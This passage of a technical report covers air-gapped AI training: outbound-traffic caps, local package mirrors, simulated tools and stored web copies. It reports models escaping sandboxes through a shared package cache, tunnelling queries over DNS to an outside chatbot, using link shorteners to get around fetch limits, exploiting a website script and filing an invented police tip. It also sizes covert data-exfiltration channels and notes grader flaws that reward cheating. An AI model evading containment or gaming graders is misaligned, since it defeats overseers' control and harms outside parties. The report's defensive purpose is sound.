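With the sandbox in the secured network, the developer must still keep the outbound flow under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning, extracting only the necessary information, aggregating results, or sending out a high-level plan for a less capable model to execute. They propose these methods for model outputs in general, but in training, a method must also preserve the link between the score and the tokens the model itself generated.

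Removing the reasoning preserves this connection, because the trainer can match the returning score to the full record in the enclave. The drop from 400 GB to 40 GB in the reference case therefore doesn't change what the model learns. But any monitor that reads the reasoning must also run in the enclave.

The difficulty is in the harness, the program around the model that manages the loop. It passes tool calls to the sandbox and controls how much of the history the model receives. DeepSeek moved the harness and the complete state of each attempt off its GPU servers and onto its sandbox platform, so that an attempt would not be lost when another job took over the GPUs. In the SL5 design, the same arrangement would put the harness outside the enclave. The enclave would then have to hold back the reasoning from each response and restore it when the harness requested the next response.

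The developer could instead run a signed harness in the enclave and send out only tool calls. That is simpler to secure, but every change to the harness would need testing and a new signature. In either case, if the harness shortens a long history, the trainer needs the shortened version that the model saw.

Extracting only the necessary information also works, and where each tool runs can make a large difference. Amazon's file editor reads and checks the whole file before making a change, even when the model has seen only part of it. If an editor in the enclave rewrote a 40 KB file to change one line, it could send all 40 KB back to the sandbox, whereas an editor running next to the sandbox would need only a 200-byte instruction. Ten such rewrites would send 400 KB, which is 100 times the 4 KB that the reference case allows for a whole attempt.

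Aggregation does not work for commands, because a sandbox can't execute the average of eight commands. The model could send fewer messages by putting several commands in one script, but it would then have to act without seeing the intermediate results. Aggregation is more useful for reporting to researchers in the secured network. They can follow most of a run through success rates and other statistics, which take very little space. They also need to read some full attempts to check whether the model is cheating. A random 0.1% of the reference case's attempts, including the reasoning, would come to 400 megabytes (MB).

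Sending a plan to a weaker model causes the most trouble in training. The weaker model writes the commands, so the trainer can train the protected model only on the tokens in its plan. A good plan may fail because the weaker model makes a mistake, and the protected model gets no practice at running tests or recovering from its own errors.

The extra failures also make the scores less informative. Suppose that when the protected model acts for itself, a good approach passes 90% of the time and a poor one 10%. When a weaker model carries out the plan, the good approach passes only 40% of the time and the poor one still passes 10%. The number of attempts needed to tell the two approaches apart is proportional to

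(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. This comes to 0.28 when the model acts for itself and 3.67 when it relies on the weaker one, so the developer needs about 13 times as many attempts. If each plan takes 300 tokens, or 1.2 KB, 13 plans come to almost 16 KB. The commands for one ordinary attempt take 4 KB, so in this example sending plans would increase the outbound traffic.

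The result would be different for a very long task. If the commands took 100,000 tokens, or 400 KB, 13 short plans would still be much smaller. Plans also make more sense after training, when a protected model can direct research experiments and nobody needs to attribute the results to particular tokens.

### The interface that remains

After these reductions, four kinds of message need to cross the inner boundary during an attempt.

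- **Task, inward:** the description of the problem and the available tools.
- **Tool call, outward:** an attempt number, a step number, the name of a tool from a fixed list, and the tool's arguments. One of the tools signals that the attempt is over.
- **Observation, inward:** the same two numbers, followed by the tool's output up to a fixed length.
- **Score, inward:** the attempt number and a number within a fixed range.

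A guard can check almost all of this. It can reject an unknown tool, a step out of sequence or a message that is too long. The weak point is the tool's arguments, which may contain any command or program, so they could also carry hidden data.

The developer could limit the bytes that each attempt may send, but would still need a cap on total traffic. A limit of 20 KB, five times the average in the reference case, would leave room for an unusually long program. Across 10 million attempts, however, it would permit 200 GB, more than the 144 GB copy of the weights that a thief might try to remove. The right level for the total cap is hard to judge without a working example. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project page from the research training programme MATS.

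Observations need a length limit even though they flow inward. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a standard command that prints the same line forever, and the recorded output grew to tens of gigabytes. If 20 GB of such output entered the enclave over an ordinary connection, the acknowledgements sent back out could total about 200 MB, as much as the commands for 50,000 attempts. The software on the sandbox side should therefore truncate long outputs before sending them.

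The grader should send the score over a separate connection that the agent's sandbox can't use. Amazon found that a program with access to a grading sandbox could alter the reward by changing the files there, and it now requires a secret token for each sandbox. Each score must also stay tied to a single attempt. If the grader sent back only the average for a group of eight attempts, the trainer couldn't identify which ones had succeeded.

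## Replacing outside packages, tools and services with local copies

A sandbox inside the secured network can execute the model's commands, but many commands depend on machines outside the network. In the date-fixing task, the model might notice that a library is missing and run the standard installer, which tries to download it from a package registry, a public collection of ready-made software components. On an air-gapped network, that request fails. To keep the task usable, the developer has to copy the outside service, imitate it, or remove the need for it.

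| Outside service | What it does for a task | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Supplies software libraries | A copy |
| Code host | Supplies a project's source code and history | A copy that ends where the task begins |
| Container image store | Supplies the software a sandbox starts with | A copy |
| Commercial API (an interface for requests from other programs) | Returns data such as flight prices | An imitation, or stored replies |
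| Business application | Keeps records such as bookings or calendars | A self-hosted copy if the owner offers one, otherwise an imitation |
| Hosted model judge | Scores the model's work | A model running inside |
| Logging and metrics | Record what happened | A local service that sends nothing back to the sandbox |
| Login service | Confirms who is making a request | Nothing, since a sandbox can do without it |

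A package or an image is a file, so a copy works as well as the original. A booking system is harder to replace because its responses depend on changes made by earlier requests. Logging and login are there for the developer and aren't needed for the task, so they can be left out of the sandbox without affecting the model.

### Coding tasks that run without a network

Most public coding tasks are built from a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that fixed a reported bug. The environment contains the project as it stood before the fix, the software it depends on, and tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. Whoever builds the environment needs internet access to download that software, but the model doesn't need internet access later if everything is already in place.

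Builders first pin the dependencies, recording the exact version of each, because a newer version could change the test results. They then install everything into a container image, a file used to start any number of identical sandboxes. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a simple automatic procedure that picks a Python version from the year of the code change, installs the listed dependencies, and adds any missing modules that cause errors when the tests run. The procedure accepts the environment if a test that failed before the known fix passes after it.

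*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, OpenSWE, which produced 45,320 environments from 12,800 Python projects. One AI agent reads each project's setup instructions, a second writes the recipe for the image, and a third writes the test script. The software then runs the tests on the original code, where they must fail, and again with the fix, where they must pass. A fourth agent reads the logs to check that the tests ran and that the script didn't simply report success.

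In a pilot, builds failed most often because connections were slow or broke during installation. The team therefore prepared base images for eleven Python versions, set up package mirrors (local copies of registries), and kept the projects' code in a local store instead of downloading it each time. Developers on an air-gapped network need the same measures, which helped here even though the machines had internet access.

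None of this work involves the protected model. OpenSWE's agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download. A developer could build the environments on ordinary cloud machines and bring the finished images in through the staging area, without sending anything out of the secured network.

A local copy can also remove a way for the model to cheat. Fu and colleagues discarded every attempt in which the model had pulled newer code from the project's repository, because that code might contain the answer. A model in a sandbox without network access can't fetch that code, but the copied project history has to stop before the fix, or it will contain the answer too.

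### How many projects survive the process

The share of projects that builders can convert automatically depends mostly on what they count as success. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) counts any image that builds without errors as a success. By that measure, its method succeeded on 180 of 200 projects and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 171. *EnvAgent* (2026) also requires the image to run. Its agents succeeded on 67% to 91% of 54 projects, depending on the underlying model, compared with 37% to 52% for two earlier methods.

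Each training task needs a reliable test as well as a working image, because without the test it gives no usable score. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) required the tests to switch from failing to passing, and the best system succeeded 37.7% of the time on 40 projects in nine programming languages. *DockSmith* (2026) later raised that to 39.7% with a model trained for the job. Kimi-Dev's procedure had a higher success rate of 60% (3,846 of about 6,380 tasks), but those tasks came from a collection that others had already filtered.

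Starting from unfiltered pull requests gives much lower yields. The first automatic pass in *SWE-Compass* (2025) worked for about 2% of them, and expert help raised that to about 8%, leaving about 4,000 images. OpenSWE's pipeline handled about 572,000 pull requests, so its yield was also about 8%, although the team left out tasks that already existed in two other collections. A low yield isn't a serious obstacle when public code is so plentiful, but it would matter more for a developer who wants tasks from one particular company's software.

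Fu and colleagues list the size of the main public collections:

| Collection | Projects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 2,400 |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 10 | 4,600 |
| SWE-rebench | 3,500 | 21,300 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2,700 | 32,700 |
| OpenSWE | 12,800 | 45,300 |
| Scale-SWE | 5,200 | 100,000, of which 20,200 are public |

R2E-Gym has only 2,400 images for its 4,600 tasks because the tasks are synthetic and several can share an image. SWE-smith also generates tasks instead of collecting them.

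An environment that works for its builder may still fail elsewhere. Fu and colleagues could use only 18,800 of SWE-rebench's 21,300 tasks, because in the other 12% the known correct fix did not pass on their machines. Amazon lost a smaller share, 11 of 500 solutions, when it blocked outbound traffic. The developer should therefore repeat the two test runs with the network disconnected before bringing an image into the cluster, where repairs are slower.

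A model may learn little even from a working task. In one OpenSWE example, the bug report included the file and the text to change, which made the fix trivial. In another, the test accepted the first seven characters of an identifier, although the report specified all of them. To find tasks of useful difficulty, the team had GLM-4.7, another openly available model, attempt every task four times and kept those it solved once or twice, which left about 9,000 environments. Construction had cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. The attempts cost another $576,000, bringing the total to about $163 for each environment kept.

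The reference case's 10 million attempts would average about 220 per task across all of OpenSWE, or about 1,100 per task across the 9,000 selected tasks. With that much repetition, a model may learn the particular projects more than the general skill. In the OpenSWE experiments, which trained models on recorded solutions rather than by reinforcement learning, scores were still rising when training ended. An isolated developer would probably want regular deliveries of new tasks rather than one large import.

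### What the copies weigh

In the Graph-Guided study, the average image size ranged from 1.0 GB to 4.1 GB, depending on the method that built the image. At those sizes, OpenSWE's 45,320 images would take between 45 and 188 TB. The actual total should be lower, because images built from the same base can share most of their files. DeepSeek's sandboxes used over 130 TB of software in one week, so these are normal amounts for a large developer.

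A 10-gigabit data diode could bring in 188 TB in about 42 hours. If the developer follows the SL5 draft's strict ban on external links, it could bring the data in on ten 20 TB disks instead. Screening that much software will take far longer than moving it.

Some of the extra size is worth keeping on an isolated network. The study's own method produced images averaging 3.3 GB, three times as large as Claude Code's, partly because it installed a set of compilers in 139 of the 200 projects. These compilers mostly waste space when an agent is online and can download one if it needs it. An agent on an isolated network can't, so having them in the image may let it finish a build that would otherwise fail.

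Tasks in which the model chooses its own libraries also need a package mirror. Developers often use a proxy instead, which forwards requests to the public registry and stores the results. Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that the sandbox in OpenAI's chatbot lets package installers fetch from curated internal proxies and blocks other internet requests from the user's code. This setup limits what the code can reach, but unlike a mirror filled in advance, a proxy that fetches missing packages still needs an outside connection. If the mirror lacks a package, the attempt has to continue without it, and staff can decide whether to include the package in the next delivery.

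### Imitating services that remember

Suppose the model has to move a passenger to a later flight. It looks up the booking, changes it, and looks it up again to confirm. The second lookup must show the new flight, so the replacement for the airline's system has to keep track of changes.

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes three approaches: calling the real service, having a language model write the replies, and running tools offline against a stored database. Real services give the most authentic replies, but an air gap rules them out unless the developer can install the actual application inside the cluster. Offline tools are faster and cheaper to call, and they actually change the stored records. Developers have used them mostly for testing and less for training, because a reliable set takes a lot of manual work to build.

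A mock API is one such offline tool, which accepts the same requests as the real service and replies in the same format. Small errors in it can mislead the model. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked its mock tools against recorded exchanges with the real service by restoring the mock to the state the service had been in and sending the same request. A basic version of the mock tools had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53.3%. It often rejected valid but complicated requests because of rules that the real service does not have, and it returned generic error messages instead of the service's specific codes. A model trained on it could learn to avoid requests that would have worked.

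A developer can collect the recorded exchanges outside the boundary with a public model, then build and check the mock there. The recordings will not include requests that only the protected model would make.

### Language models in the role of the tool

A language model can imitate a service that nobody has programmed. In *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training models to plan long series of tool calls, a language model wrote every tool reply. It received the user's request, a shortened history of recent calls, a description of the tool and the details of the new call, then wrote a short reply in the style of a real tool. *Gecko* (2026) first checks that a call is valid, then has a model write the reply, updates an estimate of the current state, and compares that state with the user's goal. It uses the result to try out plans before running them on real tools.

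The main weakness is in tracking changes to the system's state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the state. When the correct result was no change, the models got the state right 97% to 100% of the time. When something had to change, accuracy fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the correct new state in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve.

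Its written replies were correct far more often, at 80%, 76.5% and 26%. In the flight example, the simulator would confirm the new booking in its reply but leave the old one in its records. The model in training would get no sign of the error until a later lookup contradicted the reply or the grader marked a correct action as a failure.

The test was strict. Any difference from the expected state counted as an error, some tools depended on information such as the time of day that might not appear in the stored state, and the main results came from models running without their reasoning modes. Even so, errors accumulate. If a simulator gets each change right with probability s, and the errors are independent, the records are still fully correct after n changes with a probability of

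sⁿ

If a model simulating a tool gets each change to the tool's state right 95% of the time, the chance that the state is still correct after ten changes is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. Liu and colleagues trained a small model of 4 billion parameters specifically for simulation, and it matched the correct state more often than any of the seven larger models. But where the tool's code is available, as it was in this test, running the code is usually better.

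### Training on simulated tools compared with real ones

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They used OfficeBench, a set of tasks in applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulator-written records of attempts, then gave it 64 steps of reinforcement learning on single-application tasks. One version trained in the original software. The other trained with OpenAI's o4-mini, which simulated the software and judged whether the model had succeeded. They then tested both versions on harder tasks that involve two or three applications.

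| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After practice in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulation gave better results than the software it imitated, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simulation's error messages. The real software returned short, fixed failure notices. o4-mini instead explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the model could correct itself and earn the reward. If that explanation is right, developers could get some of the same benefit by writing better error messages for the real software.

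With recorded attempts, the simulated data did about as well as the same amount of data from real environments on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, which covers shopping, web browsing and operating systems. It did better on τ²-bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop. More simulated data improved the results further. The simulator still needed real examples to imitate, from 76 for the office tasks to about 5,000 for customer service.

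*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) found a similar effect for phone interfaces. Training only on simulated screens raised a small model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, from 0% to 9%. This beat a method that used a stronger model to help collect training data in the test environment itself. The result is weak evidence about frontier training, though, because the model still failed most tasks.

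These results are compatible with the poor record-keeping that Liu and colleagues measured. A model trained in a simulator with a few wrong records can still learn to look up a booking before changing it, and office tasks in a single application give errors little time to build up. Errors are more likely to harm training on long tasks with many linked records. Nobody in these studies trained a frontier model, whose remaining mistakes may involve the details a simulator gets wrong.

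Imitations also tend to be too predictable. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) observes that most tests of tool use have well-formed requests, stable tool descriptions and tools that always behave the same way. Robotics researchers had the same problem earlier and began varying their simulations at random, so that the real world would look to the robot like one more variation. AgentRobustBench applies this idea to language models. A developer could do the same by making a mock service occasionally time out or return an incomplete reply.

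Simulated users are another difficulty, because many services involve a customer who may change their mind or leave out a detail. τ²-bench uses GPT-4.1 to play the customer, so Li and colleagues did not compare real and simulated practice on that benchmark. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cites work by Seshadri and colleagues concluding that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in agent testing. The vetted raters on the secured network could play the customer in a small share of conversations to check whether the simulated customers are misleading.

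Simulating a tool with a language model has a security advantage because the model writes what a command would have returned without executing anything. The ban on unreviewed code in the weight enclave therefore doesn't obviously exclude it. The developer could run a signed simulator in the enclave, so that tool calls would not cross even the inner boundary. Fu and colleagues mention SWE-World, a project that extends this approach to coding by replacing the sandbox with trained models.

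Simulating services with a language model reduces outbound traffic but uses computing power. Over the reference case's 200 million steps, the simulator would generate 60 billion tokens, assuming 300 tokens per reply, compared with 100 billion for the model in training. By contrast, Amazon's real sandboxes cost at most 4% as much as its GPUs. Simulation therefore makes most sense for services that the developer cannot copy or program. An isolated developer would need a model it can run itself, since o4-mini is available only as a hosted service.

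### Environments from vendors

Developers can also buy environments. In 2025, Greenbot, relaying reporting by TechCrunch, named Mechanize, Surge and Prime Intellect among the suppliers and said that Anthropic reportedly planned to spend over $1 billion on environments. Prime Intellect runs an open platform where outside developers share environments, while the large AI companies keep theirs private.

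Purchased environments suit an isolated network because they are code that only has to be brought in once, but they are harder to fix after delivery. Ross Taylor, who formerly led AI research at Meta, told TechCrunch that even the best public environments "typically don't work without serious modification". Normally, the vendor would look at failed attempts and send a corrected version. On an isolated network, the vendor can't see those attempts because they contain the protected model's outputs. The developer's staff have to fix the environment themselves or write a bug report that omits the outputs, and writing such a report adds days to each correction.

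A contract can prevent some of this. The developer could require every environment to start on a disconnected machine, with no licence check over the internet, no usage reports to the vendor and no hosted judge. It could also ask for a known correct solution to each task, to confirm that the scoring rule accepts that solution and rejects an unfinished one. The developer still needs to screen the package for malicious code, like all outside software.

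OpenAI's Sherwin Wu doubted in 2025 that such start-ups could serve AI companies well, because research changes so quickly. Slower delivery makes this problem worse for an isolated developer. By the time an environment passes review, it may already be too easy for the model.

### Shared services as a way out

Sandboxes usually reach the local copies through shared servers, one for packages, one for logs and one for logins, each connected to thousands of sandboxes. These servers often have wider access than the sandboxes, and a weakness in one can undo the isolation of every sandbox that uses it.

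In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident involved a package cache that the sandboxes could reach, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in force when nobody is using them.

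OpenAI also reduced the number of outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. In October 2026, the company reported that it had used a large amount of computing power to have AI agents search for weaknesses in those that remained. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", the company said, as quoted by Business Standard. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network limits and informed the vendors.

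The statement does not establish how serious the weaknesses were or whether a model in training would have found them unprompted. But OpenAI had chosen to keep these services after a major incident, when it had good reason to be careful. It's hard to argue after this that a connection is safe because it carries only measurements or login requests. The company has since decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that cut off the whole cluster, with virtual machines and restricted sandboxes inside.

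An air gap cuts off the internet but leaves shared services inside the secured network. A compromised package server could still give a model access to researchers' computers or let separate runs of the model exchange data. OpenAI now has its strongest models test for both problems by trying to escape and to contact agents they should be isolated from.

Contact between attempts can also spoil the training. GRPO assumes that the attempts in a group differ only in what the model did. If the model leaves a file on a shared server in one attempt and finds it in another, the second attempt may pass without the model solving the task, and training will reward whatever the model did in that attempt.

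### Separate copies for every run

The safest arrangement gives each training run its own read-only copy of everything it may need, with no place where two sandboxes can both write. For packages, the developer can attach a fixed set of files to each sandbox as a read-only disk. The installer reads from that disk, so there is no package server to attack. The developer adds new packages only between runs, which also keeps the tests from changing halfway through training.

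A booking system or a calendar has to accept changes, so each attempt needs a private copy that starts from the same saved state and is deleted afterwards. If the application takes up 10 GB, full copies for the 32,000 sandboxes in a large DeepSeek job would need 320 TB. With copy-on-write, all the sandboxes read the same original and store only their own changes. Assuming 50 MB of changes per sandbox, they need 1.6 TB in total.

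Logs and metrics need no reply, so they don't require a two-way connection. The machine that hosts the sandbox can record the sandbox's activity from outside it and send the records over a one-way link to a separate file for each attempt, so the sandbox needs no connection to the log server. The programs that later read those files still process text written by the model, and a flaw in one of them could be as dangerous as a flaw in the sandbox. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI's stricter sandboxing rules also cover such programs.

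Of the three, a login service is the hardest to connect safely because it has to reply to requests. It is also the easiest to remove, because the host already has a record of which attempt it started in which sandbox and can label every message itself. The sandbox then never has to hold a password.

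## Replacing the live web with stored or simulated pages

A developer can copy a package registry because coding tasks need a fairly predictable set of packages. A research question can lead to almost any page on the web, and the model selects pages during the task. Other web tasks, such as booking a table or filling in a form, need a site that responds to clicks. An air-gapped network has no live web, so the developer needs a substitute.

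### How a web request carries data out

Browsing brings in much more data than it sends out, but every request gives some data to whoever runs the site. When a model searches for a drug's side effects, the search terms usually become part of the page's address, which the site's server can record. An address of 2,000 characters can hold about 1,500 bytes of arbitrary data, and a form can hold far more.

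A model limited to a fixed list of approved pages can still send out small amounts of data through its choice of which page to open. If it may open any of 1,024 pages on a site, each visit can send the site's owner log2(1,024) = 10 bits. Twenty-six visits could therefore send a 256-bit encryption key.

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got around its network restrictions through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns site names into network addresses. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, the model had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a text they had written. Its search tool did not find the answer, and the network blocked other search engines, but OpenAI had not filtered DNS lookups. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* explains that the model hid its questions in domain names and used a public DNS service to reach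 an outside chatbot. The model tested the connection by asking for the capital of France.

A domain name has at most 253 characters, so one lookup can carry around 150 bytes, enough for several encryption keys. Moving the 144 GB compressed copy of the weights this way would take almost a billion lookups, or 111 days at 100 per second.

A request to a live website can also change something outside the cluster. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. In one run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and their system flagged it as spam. Claude also used link-shortening services to get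 around limits in its page-fetching tool. Creating a short link gives the full address to another company, which stores it.

In the SL5 design, a sandboxed browser on the secured network could not reach the live web, because no link crosses the outer boundary. A substitute on the secured network can answer the browser's requests instead.

### A stored crawl with its own search engine

The closest substitute for the live web is a stored copy of real pages that the model can use without an internet connection. A program called a crawler, running outside the secured network, follows links and downloads pages. The developer strips out menus and adverts, removes duplicates, splits long pages into passages and builds a search index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. A vector index stores a list of numbers for each passage. Passages on similar subjects have similar numbers,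 so a search for "heart attack" can find a page that only mentions "myocardial infarction". The model gets one tool to search the index and another to open a stored page.

Search-R1, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, used a small corpus of this kind for reinforcement learning. It consisted of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words. The text takes up roughly 13 GB, and a vector index with 768 numbers per passage takes up more:

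21,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 65 GB

The whole search engine therefore fits in the memory of one large server. The team trained openly available Qwen2.5 models on questions with known answers. A model could search several times, received three passages each time, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one. Across seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% correctly. The same model scored 30.4% when it only received relevant passages before answering, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search tool.

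A copy of the wider web is much larger but still manageable. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web, typically collects two to three billion pages in each crawl, or around 400 TB of uncompressed data. A 10-gigabit data diode could bring this in in under four days. Storing one vector per page for 2.5 billion pages would add 7.7 TB. If the developer imports a new crawl every month and spends a week screening it, the pages will be roughly one to five weeks old when the model reads them.

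Old pages do little harm to most training tasks, because the correct answer only has to match the stored pages. They also make scores more comparable, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and a live page could change or go offline between attempts. The developer should set the sandbox's clock to the date of the crawl, or the model may reject the stored pages as outdated.

Missing pages are a bigger problem. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), deals with them by collecting the pages for each question in advance. It builds on OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The team gathered pages that support the steps to each answer, had people verify them, and added related pages as distractors. The resulting fixed corpus has about 100,000 documents for 830 questions, averaging about six supporting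 documents per question.

An ordinary crawl would cover such questions less well. If it contains each necessary page with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that it contains all six is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

A developer who starts with questions written for the live web could therefore lose almost half of them, or fewer if several pages contain the same fact. Writing the questions from the stored pages avoids this loss, but the model then gets no practice finding the kind of page crawlers tend to miss.

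The quality of the local search engine also matters. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search. It answered 70.1% correctly, with fewer searches, using a vector index built with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an openly available model. Search-R1 reached only 3.9% with keyword search, on questions much harder than those it had trained on. These results are from August 2025, and newer models probably do better, but an isolated developer still can't buy search from Google and has to build a good engine itself.

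If the developer ran the search program in the weight enclave, searches would not count against the outbound cap, but every new crawl would have to enter the enclave too. Keeping a large index on the secured network is probably simpler. If each of the reference case's 10 million attempts made ten searches of 80 bytes, the queries would total 8 GB before packet overhead.

Either way, the index is a service that many sandboxes can reach. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend looking for weaknesses by attacking every service a model could reach. They give the internet cache as an example, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

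### Working copies of websites

Clicking "buy" on a stored page does nothing, because the program that would process the order is still on the original server. For tasks like this, the developer needs a working site with its own database.

WebArena, released by Zhou, Xu and colleagues in 2023, was an influential early collection of such sites. 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes its shop, forum, content management system and software-development platform, which come with a map and a wiki. Anyone can host the sites. The scoring rules check the outcome, so if the task is to create a code repository, the grader checks whether the site has one that meets the requirements. In the original tests, an agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the 812 tasks and people completed 78.2%. By January 2025, OpenAI's computer-using agent had reached 58.1%.

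Later collections imitate particular kinds of work more closely. REAL (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) copies 11 popular websites, including shopping, travel and professional networking sites, and fixes their data and dates so that every attempt starts from the same conditions. When it came out, the best model completed 41% of its 112 tasks. TheAgentCompany, from 2024, simulates a small software firm with its own code host, file storage and chat system, and uses language models to play colleagues.

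Working sites are useful for training as well as testing. In WebRL (2024), reinforcement learning on WebArena's sites raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 4.8% to 42.4%. But the test tasks used the same sites, so some of the gain may come from the model learning how those particular sites work.

Mistakes in the scoring rules also matter more in training than in benchmarking, because the model can learn to exploit them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that WebArena's grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a 63-minute journey. An error like that slightly distorts a benchmark score, but in a training run with hundreds of attempts per task, it can reward the model for vague or incomplete answers.

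The main limit is the number of sites, since each takes skilled work to build. A model that practises on a single shop may learn that shop's layout rather than how to shop online in general. Changing the layout, wording and page order between attempts should help, and coding agents can do much of that work outside the cluster.

### Pages written by a language model

A language model can also write the search results itself. Sun, Qiao and colleagues tested this in *ZeroSearch* (2025). They first trained a simulator on examples of useful and useless search results, so that a small change in its instructions would make it write one or the other. They then used it in place of a search engine during reinforcement learning, and made the results gradually worse. The probability of a useless result at step i of m was

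p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

If this probability starts at zero and ends at 50%, it is only 17% halfway through the run and 30% after three quarters. The model can learn the basics from good results before it has to deal with many bad ones.

The team trained a small model to search using either Google or simulators of different sizes. Its average score on seven sets of questions was 32.5% after training with Google, 33.1% with a simulator of 7 billion parameters, and 34.0% with one of 14 billion. The differences are small enough to treat as a tie. Simulators that had received instructions but no special training led to lower scores.

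The simulator was also cheaper. About 64,000 searches cost $587 through a commercial Google interface and $71 with the simulator on rented GPUs. At those rates, 100 million searches would cost roughly $920,000 with Google and $110,000 with the simulator. For an isolated developer, the more relevant comparison is with a stored index, which should be cheaper still because it doesn't generate text.

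ZeroSearch is limited as a replacement for the web because its simulator needed the question and its correct answer in its instructions. Without them, a small model would lack the information to write useful results. Including the answer works for training questions with known answers, but it helps less with intermediate steps, where the simulator may produce a made-up name or date. The simulator also can't provide a fact that is missing from both its weights and its instructions.

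Other simulators imitate whole pages and how they respond to clicks. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict the page that would follow each action, then used it to generate practice for a web agent. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presented DreamGym, which simulates several kinds of environment. On WebArena, agents trained with DreamGym did over 30% better than those trained by other methods. WebArena is itself a substitute for the live web, so that result is weak evidence of how the agents would perform on live sites.

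### What the substitutes leave out

| | Stored crawl | Working copies of sites | Pages written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh facts | Stop at the date of the crawl | Stop at the date of the copy, or are invented | Stop at the simulator's training data |
| Logins | Mostly missing, because crawlers collect public pages | Work with test accounts | The simulator may lose track of who is logged in |
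| Rare pages | Missing if the crawler skipped them | Missing unless someone builds them | Likely to contain made-up facts |
| Real errors | Mostly missing | Only those that occur in the copy or that staff add | Plausible, but possibly unlike real ones |
| Anti-bot checks | Missing | Only those that staff add | Only imitations |

Some of these gaps matter less than others. Few training tasks depend on today's news, and a model can learn to log in using test accounts. Errors are easy to add to a working site, for example by making one page in fifty fail to load.

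A developer may not want the model to learn to get past anti-bot checks. Many of Anthropic's cases began when Claude met an obstacle. In one, an analysis tool on a university's website returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a script to run its own commands on the server. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is now removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. A developer could use a self-hosted site to block the agent and reward it only if it stops and reports the problem. Teaching this on the live web would mean testing the model against somebody else's defences.

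### Tests on the live web

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for training agents on the live web. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with real search results and pages, and reported that it scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained with a local corpus. The systems also differed in training data and methods, so live web access may not account for the whole gap.

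The experiment also shows how awkward it is to train on the live web. The team needed 50 servers to handle thousands of simultaneous requests, and had to deal with sites that blocked its crawler or returned irrelevant text. It also stored search results for a week to avoid repeating searches, so the model already depended partly on cached content during training.

Other results suggest that search skills transfer fairly well. In ZeroSearch, models that had trained only on invented pages coped with real Google results when tested. WebEvolver reported a gain of about 10% over earlier self-training methods on tests that included live websites. A follow-up to the Search-R1 paper found that agents could generally use a different search engine from the one they had trained with, and did better with a better one. But when the training engine returned random passages, the model learned to stop searching.

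Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch (2025) used both stored pages and the live web. Because live search was slow, expensive and inconsistent, the team first used an offline copy of Wikipedia and local search tools to test training methods quickly, then trained on the real web. The finished model scored 43.4% on BrowseComp. The offline stage helped development, but it is unclear from this score how well the model would have done without the live stage.

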